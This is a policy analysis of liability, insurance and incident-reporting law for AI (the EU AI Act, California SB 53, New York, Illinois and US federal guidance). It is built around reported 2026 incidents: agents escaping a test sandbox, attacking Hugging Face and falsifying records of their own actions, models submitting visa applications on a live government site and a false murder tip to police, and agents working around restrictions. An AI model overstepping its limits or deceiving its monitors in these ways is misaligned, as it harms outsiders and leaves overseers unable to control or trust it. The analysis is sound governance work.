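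A court can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. The same month, a woman who feared her former boyfriend asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. She needed no proof of a past injury, but she had to know who might hurt her, and the people at the school in Tumbler Ridge had no such warning.

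### Losses that liability does not reach

Product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property. When a product causes only financial loss, American courts usually limit the buyer to claims under its contract, and software contracts often limit what the seller owes. The mail-order firm whose agent emptied the customer database might recover little more than its subscription fee. American courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property. The European directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the firm could not claim under it.

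Outsiders with purely financial losses often have no contract to sue under. Hugging Face could have this problem if the break-in of July 2026 cost it mainly money and staff time. Organisations that pay for other people's injuries may also struggle to recover their costs. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeal court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies over children's mental health.

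When an open-weight model causes harm, it may also be unclear whom to sue. Someone who downloads a model may remove its safeguards and build a product on it, and the original developer will then argue that the dangerous version was not its own. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software in its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. This division is sensible when the company can pay damages, but it gives an injured person little if the only identifiable party is a hobbyist. Courts will also have to decide whether a large company that gives away weights to attract customers is acting commercially.

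Even a clearly liable developer can pay only what it has. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the risk. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by only $50 million, and a developer that cared only about money would leave it out.

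### Insurance and harm to outsiders

Insurance could make some of that money available. It could also make developers less careful, because somebody else would pay for their mistakes. Economists call this problem moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers can more than offset it by acting like private regulators. They can charge risky customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them unless they take certain precautions.

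How much insurers can add to safety depends partly on who gets hurt. In a product accident the victims are customers, so a dangerous product can cost its maker sales as well as damages. A non-product accident harms outsiders, who have no business to take elsewhere. Trout expects insurers to add much less for product accidents, because the market already encourages some care, and to add most for catastrophes that harm outsiders. The deaths in Garcia and Raine belong with product accidents, although a lonely teenager is unlikely to compare chatbots' safety records. The Hugging Face break-in is a clear non-product accident, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave because of it.

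Ordinary insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against them, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would still bear the risk itself.

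Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the idea but did not fund the research. The article also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or rewarded customers for ticking boxes and hiding information. Pricing would be especially difficult for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a record from which to estimate their frequency. Insurers could make better estimates if developers were willing to tell them about near misses.

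### Candid reports as evidence

Developers have good reason to hesitate over incident reports. A useful report explains what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details help engineers prevent the next failure but could equally help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew.

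In their October suits, the attorneys general used OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in against it, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Writing that early signals "should have" rather than "could have" led to a faster response may therefore cost a company a lot of money. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when it disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company had found the tip in late September, and the police used those dates to criticise the delay.

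Existing law only partly protects companies from having their repairs and investigations used against them in court. Federal courts bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a defect, so that makers aren't afraid to fix their products. California's courts allow such evidence in strict-liability claims, which matters for the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Neither approach generally protects a company's written account of what went wrong. Companies can often keep an investigation confidential by putting lawyers in charge of it, but then other developers learn nothing from it.

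Supporters of a legal shield argue that people will not write frankly if their words could be used against their employer in court. Congress accepted this reasoning when it limited the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits, and GovAI, a think tank, has proposed a safe harbour for AI companies. The argument against a shield is that injured people have few other sources of evidence. A crash investigator can examine wreckage, but only the developer has a model's training records and internal warnings. A company might put damaging facts into a protected report to keep them out of court. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, so a broad shield could lead to more failures even if it made reports franker.

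It is unclear how much disclosure the fear of lawsuits suppresses. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of incidents in 2026, and OpenAI did so while families were suing it. But those incidents had already become public or affected outsiders, and nobody can count the reports that companies decided not to write. The aviation rule, which shields conclusions but not facts, is probably the best model. An AI law could protect an engineer's opinion that a safeguard was inadequate, while leaving the logs, test results and dates of internal warnings available to the people who were harmed.

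## The EU AI Act: product rules applied to general-purpose models

Lawsuits usually deal with a dangerous product after it has hurt somebody, but the European Union also sets conditions that products must meet before they can be sold. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends this approach to some AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models have no declared use, so the Act has separate rules for them. The break-ins of 2026 have become the first real test of those rules.

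### How a product gets its CE mark

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only what a product must achieve. For example, a toy must not choke a small child. At the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, committees of technical experts, many from industry, work out the details in harmonised standards. The toy standard gives the size of a test cylinder, and any part that fits inside it is too small for a toddler's toy. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show that its toy is safe in some other way. If it follows the standard, authorities must presume that the toy meets the legal requirement unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

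The maker then carries out the conformity assessment. Makers of most toys and household electronics do this themselves, by testing the product, putting the evidence in a file and signing a declaration. For riskier products, such as pacemakers, a notified body must examine the evidence. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national government has authorised. In either case the maker puts the letters CE on the product and can sell it in every EU country. On many products the mark is only the maker's own statement, though shoppers may take it for official approval.

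National market surveillance authorities check these statements. They buy and test products and demand the maker's file, and they can order a repair, a withdrawal from sale or a recall. Self-assessment therefore works only as well as these checks. Outside examiners can also miss problems. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors caught it in 2010.

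### A hiring tool under the Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the risk of their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and a "high-risk" category for uses in fields such as education, credit and employment. One example of a high-risk use is software that sorts CVs.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applications for office jobs. The Act requires the company to identify the risks to applicants, check the training data for bias, keep logs, write instructions for employers and design the program so that a person can overrule it. The program must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. If, in a test, the program shortlists 200 of 1,000 qualified men and 120 of 1,000 equally qualified women, the company has found a bias, but the Act does not specify how small the gap must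 become or how many test applications are enough.

European product law leaves the details to standards committees. This works well for setting the size of a toy's parts, but a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. It can more easily prescribe how to measure unequal treatment.

The company may assess the hiring program itself. The Act requires a notified body mainly for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for AI in products that already need one. The company signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark and enters the program in an EU database. A substantial change to the program requires a new assessment, unless the company planned for the change in the original one. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are based on much the same idea.

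Once employers are using the program, the company must monitor how it performs, and a national authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These requirements do not apply yet, largely because the standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure meant to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard gives makers the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the maker of the hiring program has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

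Lawmakers therefore used a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus to postpone the requirements. For hiring tools and the other listed uses, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, it moved to 2 August 2028.

The mail-order firm's database agent would not need a conformity assessment even then, because removing duplicate customer records is not a high-risk use. The classification depends on what the agent is used for, so its ability to delete the whole database makes no difference.

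### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for models without a stated use. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while lawmakers were still amending the text, made this gap much harder to ignore.

If the hiring program runs on another company's general-purpose model, rules that depend on intended purpose put the burden on a company that knows too little about either the model or its uses. If only the program counts as a product, its maker must answer for a model that it did not train and cannot inspect. If the model also counts as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, its developer must assess it for hiring, credit, education and every other listed use, including ones it never planned.

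The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, worried about holding back European AI companies, proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December compromise has two levels of duties. Most developers of general-purpose models must document them and give the companies that build on them the information they need. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

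The Act identifies the most capable models by the amount of computing used to train them, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer knows this number before anyone has used the model, so the rule does not depend on predicting its uses. But the number is a rough measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

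General-purpose models get no CE mark, and no notified body approves them. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security writes a framework in which it defines levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. By the time it releases a model, it must send a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

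The Code requires developers to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights.

The Code takes the place of a harmonised standard, but developers that follow it are not legally presumed to comply with the Act. Each developer also largely sets its own threshold for passing. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

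Both sets of rules apply when a recruiter pastes applicants' CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under the Act, whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on its maker's legal duties. From December 2027 the recruiter's employer could therefore have to carry out a conformity assessment. Few employers are likely to realise this, and authorities would struggle to detect such use.

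### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

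*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that this definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. An agent that escapes from a test without doing damage would therefore normally not count.

Article 73 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 73 contains its own deadlines. Article 55 requires a report only "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds the deadlines:

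| Result of the incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

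The deadline for reporting an incident generally runs from when the company becomes aware of it. Under the Code, a developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Article 73, the maker must investigate. To preserve evidence, as air-crash investigators do with wreckage, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before informing the authorities.

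If the hiring program discriminated against women, its maker would probably have to report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The deadline for reporting drops to two days for certain infringements that harm people in several countries, which a program sold across Europe could easily cause. But rejected applicants seldom learn why, so the maker may not hear of the problem for a long time. Article 73 will also have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only systems that the postponed rules class as high-risk.

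### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. EU officials quoted on Euronext said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew of them. Legal commentators disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the duty is unclear. They say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the break-in, because it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious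 incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

The best argument for a duty to report probably rests on fundamental rights. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents took credentials and some internal data. If these included Europeans' personal data, the break-in could have led to a breach of data-protection obligations. The argument from harm to property is weaker because the owners still had the private code that the agents downloaded. The serious harm would have to be the loss of secrecy or the cost of securing the servers again.

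The Code is clearer than the Act about which incidents must be reported. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, which would have given it until 25 July to report. It met that deadline by telling the Commission before it went public on 21 July. But the Code cannot broaden the Act's definition, and a developer that had not signed could still argue for the narrower reading.

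The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties for advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The two positions are compatible if a company that sells a model must also answer for how it developed that model. On this reading, the Act may not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model.

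The Commission could reply that, under its 2025 guidelines, the versions a developer builds from one large training run count as the same model. If the research model shared its initial training with a product on sale in Europe, the Act might apply to it after all. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if Europeans could already use it, though no court has ruled on any of these questions.

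The Commission appears to read the reporting duty broadly. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged another escape, in May 2026, which OpenAI did not report, although the Act required it to. The models in that escape interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the May escape was reportable, the more serious attack on Hugging Face very probably was too.

### What the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic

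The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission also asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

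In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A panel of independent scientists, which the Act created to advise the AI Office, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these required the companies to disclose all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

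The question about every breach of containment may be the most valuable, because it covers escapes that did no harm, which the definition of a serious incident leaves out. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so an official request can uncover near misses that companies would not otherwise have to report.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, call the October requests an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings against both companies were in preparation and could begin in December or January, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

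Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI could invoke the research exemption, and could also object that the attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could answer that the duties already applied in July, or base its case on how OpenAI has managed the risk since August.

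### Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

The Commission says it needs no new law. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. It can also fine a company with annual sales of €20 billion up to €600 million. By comparison, Cruise paid about $2 million in total after withholding the facts of its San Francisco crash.

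These powers are much less useful before a model is on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around a product's entry to the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, noted that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. In July 2026, such a limit would have been far more useful than a recall.

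The AI Office also has to know when to use its powers. In November, The Future Society and two other groups, with the support of the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computing and test results. The criticism is fair, because a developer calculates whether its model crosses the threshold, decides how much risk is acceptable, runs many of the tests and judges whether an incident is serious enough to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident.

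Self-declaration is normal in European product law, and the maker of the hiring program will rely on it too. An authority that doubts a toymaker's declaration can buy the toy and test it, but it cannot do that with an unreleased model. The AI Office can demand a developer's training records, but it must first have some reason to ask. OpenAI failed to report the May escape, which shows that the office could easily lack such a reason.

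Benifei and the groups behind the letter agree that the AI Office needs more capacity, whatever its legal powers. It could start with the replies it already has, by comparing OpenAI's answers about the July break-in with Hugging Face's own record of the attack. If no outsider had noticed an escape, the office would need staff who can read the developer's logs and recognise what is missing.

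## American incident-reporting rules and the events they miss

California was the first American state to make AI developers report dangerous failures to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill that would also have required annual outside audits. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that the company did not have to report the break-in.

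### What California requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

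SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. These rules cover unreleased models, but companies don't have to report most cases in which they fail to keep a model under control.

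Frontier developers, large or small, have to report only "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public can also report such incidents confidentially through the portal that developers use.

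California's public-records law does not apply to these reports. The state may pass them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not name the companies.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

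The state also has few ways of finding out that a company has failed to report an incident. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something strange would have to rely on California's general protections.

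### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly did not apply.

Accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, altering them or stealing them counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so it would not have qualified even if the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights.

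Loss of control of a frontier model also counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but again no one was injured.

The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Such a risk must involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both. But the risk must also be of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below that.

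The remaining kind of incident does not require any harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article described it as expressly covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to make models exploit software flaws, not to make them deceive OpenAI. Some agents had also falsified records of their own actions, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

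The state's better argument is that small falsifications do not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. One could reply that they do show it when some 700 agents are attacking another company at the time. The question was at least arguable, and Snow answered it before the best public evidence of deception was available, in reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published later that month.

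A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but the break-in was hardly routine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

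### Proposed changes and two faster laws

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. The legislative session was in its last days, and Politico doubted that the change could pass in time.

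OpenAI's proposed wording would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" means it would also cover some failed attempts. But the proposal protects only outsiders' confidential information, so it would not have required a report when agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's own network in May, although that was the best early warning of what happened in July.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers, and OpenAI supported both:

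| State | Law | In force | Usual deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act | From 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | From 2027 | 72 hours |

A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the event. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied its definition to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. This is an improvement, because one injury can be enough and some deception counts even if nobody is injured. But whether the law covers a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would be as doubtful in New York as it was in California. If New York officials read the definition as Snow did, OpenAI would not have to report the break-in within 72 hours.

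### The federal demand and the definition of a control incident

The federal government became involved in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without permission during tests. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

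The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a further warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have reason to comply anyway, but a company that hid an incident would not clearly be breaking any law. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

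The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that is more precise but explicitly voluntary. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

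NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits may be explicit, such as a ban on internet access, or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

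The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without necessarily breaching any computer system. Stealing a model's weights is only a cybersecurity incident.

The definition largely avoids the argument over why a model misbehaved. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent deleted the customer database because it mishandled an error message (a defect), or because training had taught it to finish jobs at any cost (misalignment). Either way, nobody told it to do this, and the firm had at least an implicit rule against it. The firm could report a control incident the next morning and leave the explanation to investigators. The definition does exclude misuse. If the agent was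 obeying the instruction the dismissed employee had planted, the guidance would treat the deletion as instructed, and the event would belong with ordinary cyberattacks.

Excluding misuse could delay reports, because a developer may need days to rule out a planted instruction. Developers would do better to report promptly and correct the classification later.

The federal guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. OpenAI's agents wrote files to Hugging Face in May, which was a near miss in the ordinary sense but already a control incident under the guidance. A near miss under the guidance happens earlier. An example would be an engineer discovering that a test environment has an open internet connection before any agent has used it.

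The weakest word in the definition is "significant", because the agencies tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a common severity scale as future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and report very different events. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update its guidelines on incident response and to explore how organisations could share information.

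The October guidance could still gain some legal force through California. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but failing to meet its standards would violate California law. If the state designated the October guidance, the voluntary practices in it would become binding on developers that chose this option.

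### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

The disclosures that led to the task force's demand show how much incident reporting depends on definitions. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this case prompted the task force's first action.

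In the other test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to investigators.

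| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | May and August 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Detection by Anthropic | By 8 October at the latest | Late September |
| Notice to the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Public report by Anthropic | 9 October | 9 October |

The visa case fits the federal definition of a control incident well. The task was limited to a practice form, and the model crossed that limit 20 times without being told to. Yet the applications would not have qualified under SB 53, because they caused no injury or large loss and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. OpenAI's proposed amendment would not have covered them either, because the form is open to anyone and the model did not have to bypass a security control.

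The police tip is harder to classify, but it is probably a control incident too, because the federal definition includes implicit limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", though they did forbid the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. One could argue that the model did what it was told, since its job was to make up tasks on web pages and perform them. But no operator directed it to invent a witness statement, and any sensible person would understand that a test does not include misleading a murder inquiry. Anthropic was also partly at fault, since it could have prevented the tip with one more line of instructions.

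The notice came 81 days after the tip, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts the delay that the authorities criticised at two months. For most of that time, Anthropic did not know about the tip. SB 53's deadlines run from discovery, so if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic would probably have met its 15-day deadline. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline, because at least a week passed between detection and notice. Only better monitoring, rather than either deadline, could have shortened the wait from July to late September.

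Deadlines that run from discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that searches millions of test records will find some and have to report them. This is a good reason to combine a reporting duty with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI proposed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and the cases as much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair judgement of the harm, but Anthropic also said that most of the behaviour it reported was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI found a similar tendency in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A harmless visa application can therefore be early evidence of a fault that might matter much more in an agent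 with greater access. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began changing its training.

### Choosing what a reporting system is for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides, dams and nuclear power. They identified seven choices that the designers of any such system have to make. SB 53 makes them as follows:

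| Choice | Main options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Some of both |
| Who reports and who receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Developers and the public report to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, plus some breaches of model security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception |
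| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Possible sharing with other authorities, and an annual summary |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a flaw in the system itself, such as a tendency to work around restrictions. It becomes a situation when the system runs in an environment where the flaw could matter, such as a test with live internet access. That situation may lead to a near miss or a harm.

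The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. The threat of penalties discourages the frank reports that a system for learning needs, but a system for accountability needs penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals successfully, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. SB 53 doesn't penalise a company merely for having an incident, which should encourage reports. But it penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and a frank report might reveal such a breach.

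California could keep its mandatory reports for serious events and add a protected channel for individual engineers, similar to the one pilots use to report to NASA. With such a channel, an engineer at OpenAI who understood the message board in May could have warned somebody outside the company. But engineers could report only what the company lets its staff see.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several groups, because each sees different events. One study estimated that aviation authorities received reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. AI developers cannot rely only on their own automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

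Outsiders can help only if they know they are dealing with an AI agent. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for months, but it looked like any other spam. One of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief is for more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to the company running it. Zaheed Kara wrote the brief before either of the Anthropic cases became public.

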